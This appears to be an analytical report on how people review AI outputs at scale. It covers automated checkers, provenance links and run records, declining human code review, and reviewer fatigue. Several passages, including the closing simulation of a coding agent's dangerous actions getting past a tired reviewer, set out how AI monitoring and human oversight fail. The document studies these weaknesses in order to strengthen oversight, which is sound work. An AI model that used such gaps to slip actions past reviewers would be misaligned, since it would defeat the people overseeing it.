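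Some of the models' failures had little to do with research. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, although their instructions warned against this. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points. More reasoning raised Fable 5's accuracy from 48% to 60%, but no other model improved in both formats tested.

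A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* objected that neither side had enough resources to form a considered opinion, because researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. This is a fair criticism of *TASTE* as a measure of what models can do at their best, but it matters less for review at high volume, because the insurer's reviewers would have only six minutes per summary if they read all 1,000.

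### When one checker relies on another

Layers of checking can influence each other, though supporters of layered checking often assume something like independence. If two checkers each missed 40% of errors independently, only 16% would get past both. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) ran 16,572 audits in which models decided whether a piece of C or C++ code had a security flaw. In most audits, the models also saw notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it.

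Some of the notes falsely stated that a necessary safety check was present. Compared with true notes about the same operations, these false assurances reduced detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. Notes that falsely claimed a check was missing never significantly reduced accuracy. The models tended to look for the check and find it, whereas they often accepted an assurance without looking.

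Instructions in the prompt did not reliably solve the problem. For one model, verifying each note in a separate step and then showing which ones had failed recovered 12 points of accuracy. A second model gained about half as much, and that gain was not statistically significant. The insurer should therefore be careful about passing a note such as "policy dates verified" from its rules to its second model. If the rule has read the wrong date, the note could stop the second model from checking it, and that model is the only later stage that might detect the error.

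### Review tools on GitHub

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) examines how automated reviewers perform in everyday use. It responds to industry reports, including one by the toolmaker Qodo, which found that 80% of pull requests received no human comments once a review tool was running. Among 3,109 pull requests with AI-generated code, 45.2% of those that drew comments only from review tools were merged, compared with 68.4% of those that drew comments only from people.

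Chowdhury and colleagues also searched the tools' comments on 98 abandoned pull requests for words that indicate a serious problem, such as a crash or a security risk. In 60.2% of these pull requests, fewer than about a third of the comments contained such words, and they conclude that noise contributes to abandonment.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The study did not run the same keyword search on merged pull requests, so the comments there may have been just as noisy. A useful comment also need not contain any of the keywords. People may have ignored some pull requests because nobody wanted the change. A low merge rate is not clearly a bad sign, since a good reviewer stops bad code. The study does cast doubt on the idea that a lack of human comments means the tools reviewed the code well enough.

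### What a checker has to add

Supporters can accept most of these results and reply that a checker only needs to catch errors that people would otherwise let through. It can do that with mediocre recall, even if it does not match an expert.

In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, Knauer, Greß and colleagues (2026) had one model look for errors in 28 recently updated cancer treatment guidelines and a second model filter its list, then checked the flags by hand. The models found a median of 16.5 formal errors per guideline, such as typos and inconsistencies. They also found several mistakes that mattered clinically, including invalid scoring formulas and incorrect staging definitions. The study did not measure how many errors the models missed, but each confirmed error was one that the experts who wrote and published the guidelines had overlooked.

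The same reasoning works for the insurer. Suppose its checker finds 60% of wrong summaries, like the one that Bianchi and colleagues built, and wrongly flags 5% of the correct ones. It would flag 12 wrong summaries and 49 correct ones, and reviewing all 61 would take about 15 hours. The reviewers could spend their other 85 hours on 339 random summaries from the rest. If they catch three quarters of the errors they see, as before, the week compares with the original random check like this:

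| In 100 hours of review | Random check only | Flagged summaries first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries that reviewers open | 400 | 400 |
| Wrong summaries among them | 8 | about 15 |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 6 | about 11 |
| Errors that reach claims handlers | 14 | about 9 |

The checker nearly doubles the number of errors caught, even though it misses 40% of errors and four out of five of its flags are false. This calculation assumes that reviewers stay just as alert to flags after a long run of false ones, and to randomly chosen summaries that the checker has already passed.

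It also assumes that the insurer keeps paying for 100 hours. Reviewers would catch 9 errors in the 15 hours spent on flagged summaries, more than the four reviewers caught in a full week without the checker, so a manager could cut most of the team and still report an improvement. That would leave no random audit. If garages then changed the layout of their estimates and the checker's recall fell from 60% to 20%, the insurer would see fewer flags and might well conclude that its summaries were getting better.

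## The case for attaching evidence to every output

A full check of one claim summary takes the insurer's reviewers 15 minutes, and they probably spend most of it searching for evidence, such as the page of the policy that sets the customer's excess. Hiring more reviewers or sending them fewer summaries doesn't make that search any faster. Supporters of attached evidence want to shorten the search by attaching the sources and records to every summary.

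When an output comes without evidence, a reviewer has to search the source for whatever supports it. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) describes a project that is building a statewide database of police use of force from more than 3,500 cases and 1.5 million pages. A model can read a 35-page case file and return the name of an officer who used force, but without knowing which passage supports the name, the project's journalists often read the whole file. One of the project's engineers wrote a search for words such as "Officer" and "Captain", which cut review time sevenfold but turned up many irrelevant passages and missed relevant ones.

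A check like this also leaves no record of what the reviewer examined. If a customer disputes a payment six months later, the insurer can show that a reviewer approved the summary, but not whether the reviewer compared the repair estimate with the garage's total.

### Three kinds of record

A source link connects one claim in an output to the passage, figure or test result meant to support it. A run record logs the model version, prompt, retrieved documents and tool calls that produced the output. A review record logs who checked which parts of the output, what they checked them against, and what they concluded.

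| Record | Question it answers | Question it cannot answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source link | Where can I check this claim? | Does the output leave anything out? |
| Run record | What did the model receive and do? | Is the output right? |
| Review record | Who checked this claim, and against which page? | How carefully did they look? |

Run records, source links and review records can't replace one another. A complete run record might show that the model received the garage's estimate of $8,400, but someone would still have to compare it with the summary to notice that the summary gives $4,800. A good source link would make that comparison easy but wouldn't explain the mistake. A review record that contains only the word "approved" shows little more than that someone signed off.

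Structured evidence means all three, attached to the output in a fixed form. The fixed form lets programs use the records too. A short script can count the claims in a summary that have no link, or find every summary whose estimate nobody opened.

### How a program makes source links

The program first has to split the output into claims small enough to check one at a time. "The car was hit from behind on 9 June and repairs will cost $4,800" contains at least three claims, and a link to the police report could support the date and the type of collision while the repair cost is wrong.

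Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, built a system that does this for researchers who question a model about scientific papers. It works roughly as follows:

1. Before anyone asks a question, a model goes through each paper and lists its claims. Each claim has to be a single checkable statement that makes sense without the surrounding text.
2. The system looks for evidence in the same paper by comparing each claim with the paper's sentences. It converts both into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and keeps sentences whose similarity to the claim is above 0.75, where 1 would be a perfect match.
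3. When a model has answered a researcher's question, a separate call to a model splits the answer into claims in the same way.
4. A model picks out the papers' claims that are relevant to the question, and pairs them with claims in the answer that mean the same thing.
5. The system flags evidence in the answer as possibly unsupported if its similarity to the papers' evidence is below 0.55. Relevant claims from the papers that have no partner in the answer go on red cards headed "Claims omitted from answer".

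The red cards are unusual and valuable, since an ordinary citation can only support something that the answer contains.

Each step can fail, though. Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested claim extraction on 50 biomedical abstracts in which people had marked the sentences that make claims, and the system recovered 88% of them. It recovered 62% on 50 paragraphs whose reference claims came from another model. They suspect that errors in those reference claims explain the lower figure. A claim that the system doesn't extract gets neither a link nor a warning. At the 88% rate, two or three of the 20 claims in an insurance summary would go unlinked.

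The team also had little evidence for the 0.55 threshold, which they chose after trials with five examples and kept permissive so that users wouldn't see too many warnings. A more basic problem is that a passage can be similar to a claim without supporting it. For example, a measure of similar meaning will probably score "the garage estimates repairs at $4,800" and "the garage estimates repairs at $8,400" as a close match. The insurer would need an additional test that compares figures, dates and negations, either with fixed rules or by asking a model whether the passage supports the claim.

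Simpler matching may be enough for tables. *Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (Bölücü, Irons and colleagues, 2026) describes SCILIRE, a system that extracts data from papers into a spreadsheet. SCILIRE compares each cell with the source document by fuzzy string matching, which scores how closely two pieces of text agree character by character. Users see a graded match score instead of a pass or fail. They can also ask for the three paragraphs that best match a value, with the shared words in bold.

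Scoring how closely an output matches its source text suits names and numbers that the model should have copied exactly. One common score doubles the number of characters that match in order and divides by the total number of characters in both texts. By that measure, an output of "$4,800" scores 67% against a source figure of "$8,400", low enough to stand out among perfect matches. But if $4,800 appears elsewhere in the file, perhaps as the car's market value, the wrong figure gets a perfect score. A correct value that the model has converted from miles to kilometres might get a poor score.

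A narrower test checks only whether a source exists. Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgments to Issues*, used a model to break down about 330,000 Italian tax-court decisions into legal issues, for roughly a third of a cent each. A separate program finds the legal references in the original decision and in the model's version, converts both to standard identifiers, and deletes any reference from the model's version that it can't locate in the original. This should remove most invented citations, but it can't show that the judge relied on a law for the reason the model gives. The program will also delete genuine references that it fails to recognise in the original.

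### Finding the text that is enough

BLIP, a system by Lin and colleagues, looks for the smallest piece of the source that makes the model give the same answer again, rather than for passages that resemble the answer.

Suppose a model *L* reads a text *T* and answers a question *Q* with *A* = *L*(*T*, *Q*). A selection of sentences *P* from the text is "verifiable provenance" if *L*(*P*, *Q*) is equivalent to *A*. *P* is minimal if removing any one sentence from it changes the answer.

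A text with *n* sentences has 2^*n* possible selections, too many to try them all. For a document of about 9,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), even removing one sentence at a time from the full text would take more than 100 times as much computation as answering the question did. BLIP avoids most of that computation by working in two phases. It first divides the text into 20 blocks and ranks them by relevance to the question and answer. It gives the model the top block alone, then the top two, and so on until the model produces the original answer again. If about eight blocks aren't enough, it switches to a binary search. In the second phase, it deletes sentences from what remains, first one, then two, then four, as long as the answer stays the same. When a deletion changes the answer, it goes back to single sentences, and it repeats the whole pass until it can't remove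 anything more.

On five collections of 500 questions each, about subjects such as contracts and medical research, the final passages averaged between 3% and 11% of the text. Finding a passage took 4 to 10 seconds and cost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as answering the question.

Methods that need less computation did much worse on the same test. Lin and colleagues gave three models a question and its answer and asked which sentences the answer came from. The chosen sentences reproduced the answer in only about half to three quarters of cases, depending on the model. Retrieving the most similar 10% of the text worked in 49% to 78% of cases, depending on the collection. GPT-4o, the best of the three models, is now old, and current models would probably choose better.

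BLIP itself scores 100% by construction, because it keeps searching until it finds a passage that passes. The score also depends on another model to decide whether two differently worded answers are equivalent. In a separate test on 2,000 pairs of sentences, models judged equivalence correctly about 94% of the time.

A passage can lead a model to the right answer without supporting it. Lin and colleagues give the example of asking when a scientific paper was published. The model might get the year right from an entry in the paper's reference list for another work published that year. They say only a person can ultimately judge whether a passage supports the answer, so their system, BLIP, can also return several alternatives. The problem may not be common. On 200 questions about tables, where the researchers knew which rows held the answer, BLIP's selection always included those rows.

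Lin and colleagues warn that the method also becomes less useful when an answer involves a negation or an average. For example, if an insurance summary states that the customer has made no earlier claims, no single passage can establish that, so a reviewer has to look through the claims history.

When an answer is wrong, no passage can justify it, but a link to the source of the error is among the most useful links a reviewer can have. If the model misread $8,400 as $4,800, for example, BLIP may well trace the mistake to the line in the garage's estimate, and a reviewer who reads that line will see the right figure.

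The insurer would pay for this once per claim, or 20 times per summary, so the total might be 25 times the cost of having the model read the file once. Lin and colleagues give a price of $0.15 per million input tokens for a small model, so 25 readings of a 30,000-token file would cost about 11 cents. A stronger model would cost several times more, but still little next to the cost of ten minutes of a reviewer's time.

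### Why a link does not show what the model used

A system can record the link between a claim and its evidence while the model writes, or find it afterwards. To record links during writing, the model might add a page number after each claim, or the software might log the passages it gave the model. PaperTrail, BLIP and SCILIRE find links afterwards, so they work with text from any model.

A page number that a model writes is itself model output, so it doesn't establish where a claim came from, even if the model added it while writing the claim. The model may have taken a figure from one document, or from something it learned in training, and then cited the page that seemed most plausible. A software log is more trustworthy, but it only shows that the model was given the passage, not that the claim came from it.

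A link found later has a different weakness, because the search will accept any passage that agrees with the claim. BLIP comes closest to a causal test, and Lin and colleagues describe it as reverse-engineering the model's process. But it shows only that a passage is enough to produce the answer, and several passages may be. The same officer's name can appear in an internal affairs report, a court record and an incident summary, and BLIP can't identify which of them mattered when the model read the whole file.

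Changing the source would give better evidence of whether the model relied on it. The insurer could edit the garage's estimate to $9,100, run the model again and see whether the summary changes. This is worth doing when the same kind of error keeps coming back and engineers need to know why. It matters much less for everyday review. A handler who is about to pay a claim needs to know whether the estimate is $4,800, and a page that shows the estimate is equally useful whether or not the model relied on it.

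### What a run record holds

Run records are mostly for the people who maintain the system, but they can also help reviewers. In most of the failed agent runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring software, has drafted a standard for these records. Greptime (2026), a database company, points out that older formats covered web requests and database calls but had no entry for calling an agent. In OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, each operation gets its own entry, called a span. The main fields are these:

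| Operation | Ordinary fields | Fields that an organisation must switch on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calling the model | Model requested, model that responded, settings such as randomness, number of tokens, reason for stopping | Instructions, messages sent to the model, output |
| Retrieving documents | Data source, service used | Search query, documents found |
| Using a tool | Tool name, type and call number | Details sent to the tool, result |

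The right-hand column contains nearly everything a reviewer would want. OpenTelemetry does not record this content by default because prompts and outputs are often large and may contain personal data. For live systems where size or privacy is a concern, it recommends storing the content separately, with its own access controls, and keeping only a reference in the log. An insurer that accepted the default settings could find out which model wrote a summary and how many tokens the input contained, but not whether the input included the garage's estimate.

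Turning on the recording of retrieved documents doesn't fully solve this either. Under the standard, the record should include at least an identifier and a relevance score for each document, but it need not include the document itself. If the garage sends a revised estimate and someone saves it under the old identifier, the log will point to a version that the model never received. The insurer should therefore keep a copy of each version.

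If the inputs are saved, an engineer can run the model on them again. Lin and colleagues put the same questions to three models 50 times each with randomness set to zero, and on average 93% to 99% of the repetitions matched the most common answer word for word. Most of the answers were short, and a page-long summary would probably vary more.

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are unfinished. Boyu Wang (2026), writing for the software company TrueFoundry, reports that OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, still marked them as "Development", and had made no official release there by 21 August. A company that adopts them now should expect some field names to change.

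The European Commission's *Article 12*, the part of the EU's AI Act on record-keeping, will require high-risk systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it after it goes on sale and while it is in use. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, this duty and the one on human oversight have both been delayed until at least December 2027.

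The appliedAI Institute notes in its guide to record-keeping that the EU AI Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. The exception is remote biometric identification, for which Article 12 requires logs of the period of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. That last item is the only part of Article 12 that resembles a review record. The article doesn't require source links, so a company could comply in full while giving its reviewers only the output text.

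### One summary with its evidence

Take the summary that gives the repair estimate as $4,800, and suppose that it makes 20 claims about a file of nine documents. Four of the 20 might look like this after review:

| Claim in the summary | Source link | Automatic test | Reviewer's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3. The accident happened on 9 June | Claim form, page 1 | Supported | Correct |
| 8. The garage estimates repairs at $4,800 | Garage estimate, page 2 ("Total: $8,400") | Supported (similar wording) | Wrong, changed to $8,400 |
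| 12. The customer's excess is $500 | Policy schedule, page 3 | Supported | Correct |
| 17. The customer has made no earlier claims | None found | Unsupported | Correct, after a search of the claims history |

The automatic test was wrong about claim 8, but the link was still useful because it took the reviewer to the right line. Claim 17 was true, but the system couldn't link it to anything.

The run record also lists the eight documents the model received, the model's version and the prompt. The review record gives the reviewer's name, the time, the page opened for each claim and the verdicts in the last column. If the customer later disputes the payment, the insurer can show that a reviewer compared the estimate with the garage's total, and when.

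Now for the time saved. The timings per claim below are assumptions, not measurements:

| | Without links | With links |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding and comparing a source, per claim | 45 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Checking a summary with 20 claims | 15 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Summaries checked in 100 hours | 400 | 1,500 |
| Hours needed for 1,000 summaries | 250 | 67 |

On these assumptions, four reviewers can check every summary and have 33 hours left over. The result depends heavily on the quality of the links. When a link fails, the reviewer has to search for the evidence, which adds 45 seconds. With two failed links per summary, the team could check all 1,000 summaries in about 92 hours, but with three it would need 104, more than the 100 available. If links failed about one time in four, as the sentences GPT-4o picked out for Lin and colleagues did, the team could check only about 760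 summaries a week. That is nearly twice as many as without links, but about half the 1,500 it could check if every link worked.

The file in this example also contains an email in which the customer mentions using the car to deliver takeaway meals. The policy excludes commercial deliveries, so the insurer may owe nothing. The summary omits the email and none of its 20 links leads to it, so a reviewer could open every link, correct the repair estimate and approve the payment without learning that the email exists. Links may even make this kind of error harder to catch, because a reviewer who spends 15 minutes searching nine documents might come across the email, but one who goes straight to the right page each time almost certainly won't.

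This limits what the insurer gains. Suppose 5 of the 20 wrong summaries each week are wrong only because they leave something out. If reviewers checked everything and still caught three quarters of the other 15, they would stop about 11, roughly as many as if they used an automatic checker and reviewed the flagged summaries first.

A list of omitted claims like PaperTrail's could help, but PaperTrail uses the researcher's question to select the relevant claims, and an insurance summary isn't written to answer one particular question. A nine-document file might contain 300 claims, and a one-page summary should leave out nearly all of them. The insurer would have to supply the questions, such as whether the policy was in force, whether any exclusion applies and whether another insurer is already paying.

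In this case, the omission can be caught with less work by using the run record. The file has nine documents and the model received eight, so a rule that compares the two lists would show that the email never reached the model. If the model had received the email and ignored it, the lists would match and the rule would find nothing. Reviewers would then rely mainly on the 33 spare hours, which give them two minutes per summary to look through the documents that no link points to.

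## What happens to review when outputs outnumber reviewers

The insurer's four reviewers can fully check 400 claim summaries in their 100 hours, or 40% of the 1,000 that the model drafts each week. If the insurer doubles the model's output to 2,000, the same hours cover 20%. The team can leave some summaries unread, read all of them faster, or check each one fully and let a backlog build up.

| What the reviewers do | 1,000 summaries a week | 2,000 summaries a week |
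| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave some unread | 600 unread each week | 1,600 unread each week |
| Read all of them faster | 6 minutes each | 3 minutes each |
| Let the others wait | 6,000 waiting after ten weeks | 16,000 waiting after ten weeks |

Managers will hear about a queue quickly, because customers complain. At 1,000 summaries a week, a summary that arrives after ten weeks waits behind 15 weeks of work. If reviewers read faster instead, managers will find it much harder to notice, because the records show an approval for every summary whether the reviewer spent 15 minutes on it or three.

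The best evidence on what organisations do comes from software development, where tools log who reviewed each change. People still review a lot of code, but they review a smaller share of it than before and comment on less of what they review.

### A company that doubled its output

He and colleagues obtained the records of a medium-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

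Developers started using AI at different times, so He and colleagues could estimate its effect on output. They compared each developer's monthly pull requests before and after that developer started, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer adopted AI and kept growing with use. The company reached its target in the tenth month.

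Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The researchers had only one company-wide trend to compare over time, so something other than AI may have contributed to these changes.

| | Share early on | Share by the end | Number by the end, for every 100 pull requests early on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All pull requests | 100% | 100% | 310 |
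| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% | about 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who left a comment | about 39% | about 21% | about 65 |
| Not reviewed by a person | 11% | 32% | about 99 |
| Reviewed by an automated tool | about 19% | about 84% | about 260 |

The last column is approximate because it applies the later shares to the growth in volume. By this estimate, people reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, while the number nobody reviewed rose about ninefold. Automated tools covered most of the gap, but such tools can miss a large share of errors.

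The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer who approves without comment may have read closely and found nothing to say. But the median length of a change also grew, from 35 lines to 61. Unless reviewers spent much more time on review, which He and colleagues did not measure, they were probably reading less closely.

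The slowest changes also took longer to complete. Among changes that a person commented on, the slowest tenth originally took at least 63 hours from first commit to completion. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. For all changes, it peaked near 66 hours and then fell, mainly because the company was sending fewer of them through a review with human comments. Late in the period, the company began to approve some changes automatically after an AI review.

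So the company left more changes unread, seems to have read others faster, and made the rest wait longer. This is only one company, and it is unusual in having a public target and no limit on spending on AI tools.

A survey by Newman and colleagues, with 2,590 respondents at a much larger company, suggests that the pressure is more widespread. Among those who had worked there or elsewhere before AI-assisted coding, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder, and 22% said it had become easier. Asked about reviews less thorough than they wanted, 47% said these had become more common and 19% said less common. One developer said of colleagues who submit code that "they want an approval, they don't want a review."

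The survey is less clear about changes that skip review. When Newman and colleagues asked about pull requests merged before the respondent could review them, 19% said this happened more often than it used to and 14% said less often, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 9% of the people invited took part, and those who felt overloaded may have been more willing to respond, or less likely to because they were too busy.

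Developers who used AI to review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who did not, probably because overloaded people are more likely to try it. Most of those who used it still thought it made their reviews better and faster.

### What a steady revert rate can show

At the company that He and colleagues studied, reverts, which are pull requests that undo earlier ones, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests after AI use rose. If weaker review let many more bad changes through, reverts should have become more common.

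Developers who submitted AI-written changes were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week. They were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so the extra bug fixes seem to reflect more activity in general rather than more mistakes to repair.

Reviewers also did not approve AI-written changes more readily than other changes. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. AI-written changes were about as likely as others to receive a human review, drew about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merge.

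This is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It is weaker evidence against a general decline in reviewers' attention, which would affect both kinds of change and mostly cancel out of the comparison.

Revert rates also have a serious limitation, because they can only reflect faults that someone has noticed. A billing system that charges the late fee a day early might run for months before a customer complains. If fewer people read the code, fewer will come across such a fault by chance, so weaker review could leave the revert rate unchanged or even lower it.

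Developers can also repair a fault instead of undoing the change that caused it. He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer grew to 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They had no access to the company's list of reported bugs, so they couldn't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or with new ones in AI-written code.

The number of faults can also grow while the rate stays steady. If 2% of changes are bad, 100 changes contain 2 bad ones and 310 contain about 6. The rate also doesn't measure understanding, since nobody reverts a change merely because no one at the company understands it.

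The insurer's equivalent of a revert would be correcting a payment. The customer who received $4,800 for an $8,400 repair bill would complain, but the customer who was paid despite a lapsed policy probably wouldn't. The insurer would therefore learn about its underpayments from corrections, but very little about its overpayments.

### Review in open-source projects

Studies of public repositories cover many more projects, but "no review" can mean different things in them. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that coding agents had written for GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity. Of these pull requests, 61.38% had no recorded review, another 23% had only automated review, and people took part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

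That result looks far worse than the company's 32% without human review partly because Duma and colleagues count every pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if somebody read and approved it. About half of the company's pull requests received approval without comments.

Whether a change gets reviewed depends more on the project than on whether an agent or a person wrote the code. In repositories where the dataset had pull requests from both, a person took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' changes and 30.8% of the people's. Agents' changes there had a recorded review slightly more often (71% against 65%). Duma and colleagues' figures imply that about 74% of agents' changes in the other repositories had no recorded review. Much of the overall total of unreviewed agents' changes therefore seems to come from projects that record little review of agents' work, and the data can't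 show whether those projects treat people's work any differently.

Similar participation does not necessarily mean similar scrutiny. About 26% of human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with less than 2% of those on people's changes. Someone giving such an instruction may have studied the code closely or only seen that a test failed.

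The same caution applies to the finding in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) that reviews of AI-written code involve 11.8% more rounds of discussion. Conversations about human-written code averaged 1.76 rounds, so the increase is about one extra round in every five conversations. Some of the extra rounds are replies from AI agents. The result is evidence that people don't ignore AI-written code once they start discussing it, but a count of rounds per conversation excludes changes that nobody discussed.

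In some projects, people's code is merged without outside approval more often than agents' code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared 1,059 pull requests by agents with 953 by people in the same five repositories. When no one other than the author had approved a change, the projects merged 61% of people's changes and 12% of agents'. In most cases where a person's unapproved change was merged, the author merged it. Based on these figures and the approval rates, about 36% of people's merged changes had no outside approval, compared with about 19% of agents'.

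Bodkin and colleagues provide the broadest check, covering 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter from 224 organisations that develop AI. Another person formally reviewed about 80% of changes with no detectable AI use, and that share held steady from early 2024 through mid-2026. The share was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for changes with detectable AI use. This gap disappeared when they weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it.

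This finding is reassuring but not conclusive. Bodkin and colleagues could trace AI use in only 17% of pull requests by the end of the study, and they treat that figure as a minimum. The comparison group therefore probably included some changes written with AI, which would make any real gap look smaller.

The study found less human review for accounts that use automation to submit changes in bulk. It includes 42 such accounts, each of which merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and less than 30% later on. In repositories that were active throughout, the later figure was about 40%. High volume seems to predict missing review better than AI authorship does.

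By June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines had also fallen, to 36% of its early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and 46% for the others. Meanwhile, the median regular contributor was submitting nearly three times as much code. Multiplying the two, we can roughly estimate that the total number of comments was between unchanged and about 30% higher, so commenting grew much more slowly than the code. Commenting also lagged at He and colleagues' company, where the number of pull requests that drew a human comment rose by about two thirds while the total number of pull requests tripled.

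Reviewers may leave fewer comments per line without being less careful, since AI-written code may be wordier and AI tools may remove small mistakes before a person reviews it. But it would be surprising if three times as much code needed hardly any more discussion.

### When approval becomes a formality

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) builds on an argument from an earlier paper, *The Supervision Paradox* (2026), that human review becomes nominal when there are more outputs than reviewers can check. Reviewers keep approving outputs but no longer examine most of them, and the institution still seems to work from outside. Naito argues that this happens when people or organisations remain accountable for errors, review capacity is limited and grows slowly, and anyone can submit more work with little effort.

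Proper review is possible only while

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

where *V* is the number of outputs in a period, *L* is the time that one proper check takes, and *C* is the reviewers' available time. For the insurer, *V* × *L* is 250 hours a week and *C* is 100.

Hiring helps less than one might expect if the workload keeps growing by a fixed percentage each year. Suppose that capacity starts at *s* times the workload and then stays constant, while the workload grows at an annual rate *g*. Reviewers run out of time after

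*t* = ln(*s*) / ln(1 + *g*) years.

If the workload grows 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers adds 2.6 years before the workload exceeds their capacity. If it triples every year, which is close to the growth in pull requests at He and colleagues' company, doubling the reviewers adds less than eight months. Halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left.

Faster checking has the same limitation. If source links cut the insurer's weekly workload to 67 hours, its reviewers would run out of time again in about a year and a half at 30% growth.

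The mathematics is simple and correct, but Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis. Nobody has established how much review time different institutions have, or shown that their workloads will keep growing at a constant rate. If AI tools kept making reviewers faster at the same rate as the workload grew, the problem would not arise. Naito assumes the speedup is limited, which is plausible as long as a person still has to read and judge each output.

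There is some evidence that submissions can surge. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's total, and the trade press linked the rise to AI-assisted drafting. In October 2026, the research repository arXiv announced a limit of two submissions per person per month.

A 2017 study by Frakes and Wasserman, which Naito cites, examined what happens when each check gets less time. It looked at patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. After promotion, they searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid. This is probably the closest measured parallel to the insurer's six-minute check.

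People remain accountable, at least formally. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) found that an automated account appeared as the approver in only 54 merged pull requests (0.24%). In 33 of those, a person had already finished a review and a bot only carried out the merge. A near-total human approval rate is consistent with careful review, but also with people approving things they hadn't read.

Overloaded reviewers can protect themselves by refusing work. Naito expects some to judge submissions by the applicant's reputation or affiliation, and open-source projects show signs of something similar. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) estimates that weekly pull requests in 2025 were 6.8% above the level predicted from earlier trends, and that one-time contributors were 18.18% less likely than predicted to have a change merged. Their submissions may have become worse, or maintainers may have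 become less willing to spend time on strangers.

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, asked 239 practitioners how they handle AI-written pull requests. Respondents generally did not reject a change just because AI wrote it. They wanted a limited scope, a reason for the change, evidence of testing, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code. Without these, they were more likely to postpone the review, pass it to someone else or reject the change. These are survey answers, not observed decisions, but they describe a sensible way to save time without approving unread code.

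The insurer doesn't meet Naito's third condition, because it decides how many summaries its model drafts and outsiders can't flood it with more. Naito excludes cases where an institution controls its own caseload, such as AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff. Yet the company He and colleagues describe also controlled its own output, and its human review still declined. Evidently, a target set by management can overload reviewers as much as unlimited submissions from outsiders can.

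Naito proposes capping the hours that reviewers spend each week and carrying unfinished work over, rather than making each check less thorough. The insurer would still check 400 summaries properly, and the other 600 would wait in a visible queue. This protects the quality of review but doesn't shorten the queue, so managers would still have to reduce the number of summaries, add reviewers or openly decide which summaries can go unchecked.

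### A reviewer who tires

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who becomes less reliable with each case, whereas the capacity arithmetic treats an hour of review as equally good at any time of day.

The simulation uses 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as deleting files or deploying software. Turan deliberately included many that were hard to judge, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing a person's approval and 31 as actions to be blocked. Fixed rules and a language model give each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold go ahead automatically and the rest go to the reviewer, so a lower threshold sends the reviewer more cases.

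The reviewer catches every dangerous action at first. After *C* cases, reliability falls by two percentage points with each further case until it reaches 20%:

*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

Here *n* is the number of cases the reviewer has already handled. With *C* = 25, a reviewer who has handled 45 cases catches a dangerous action 60% of the time. If a lower threshold puts 20 more harmless actions ahead of the dangerous one, that chance drops to 20%, because reviewing each harmless action uses up some of the reviewer's attention.

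Sending more cases to the reviewer improves safety at first, because the software lets dangerous actions through on its own when few cases are reviewed. Safety then falls, because a reviewer who receives nearly all the cases gets tired and lets dangerous actions through.

| Cases before the reviewer tires | Safest share to send to the reviewer | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if every case goes to the reviewer |
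| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Even the safest setting lets through between about a fifth and more than half of the dangerous actions. The software's risk scores are poor on these difficult cases, which is also why the best policy still sends about two thirds of them to the reviewer.

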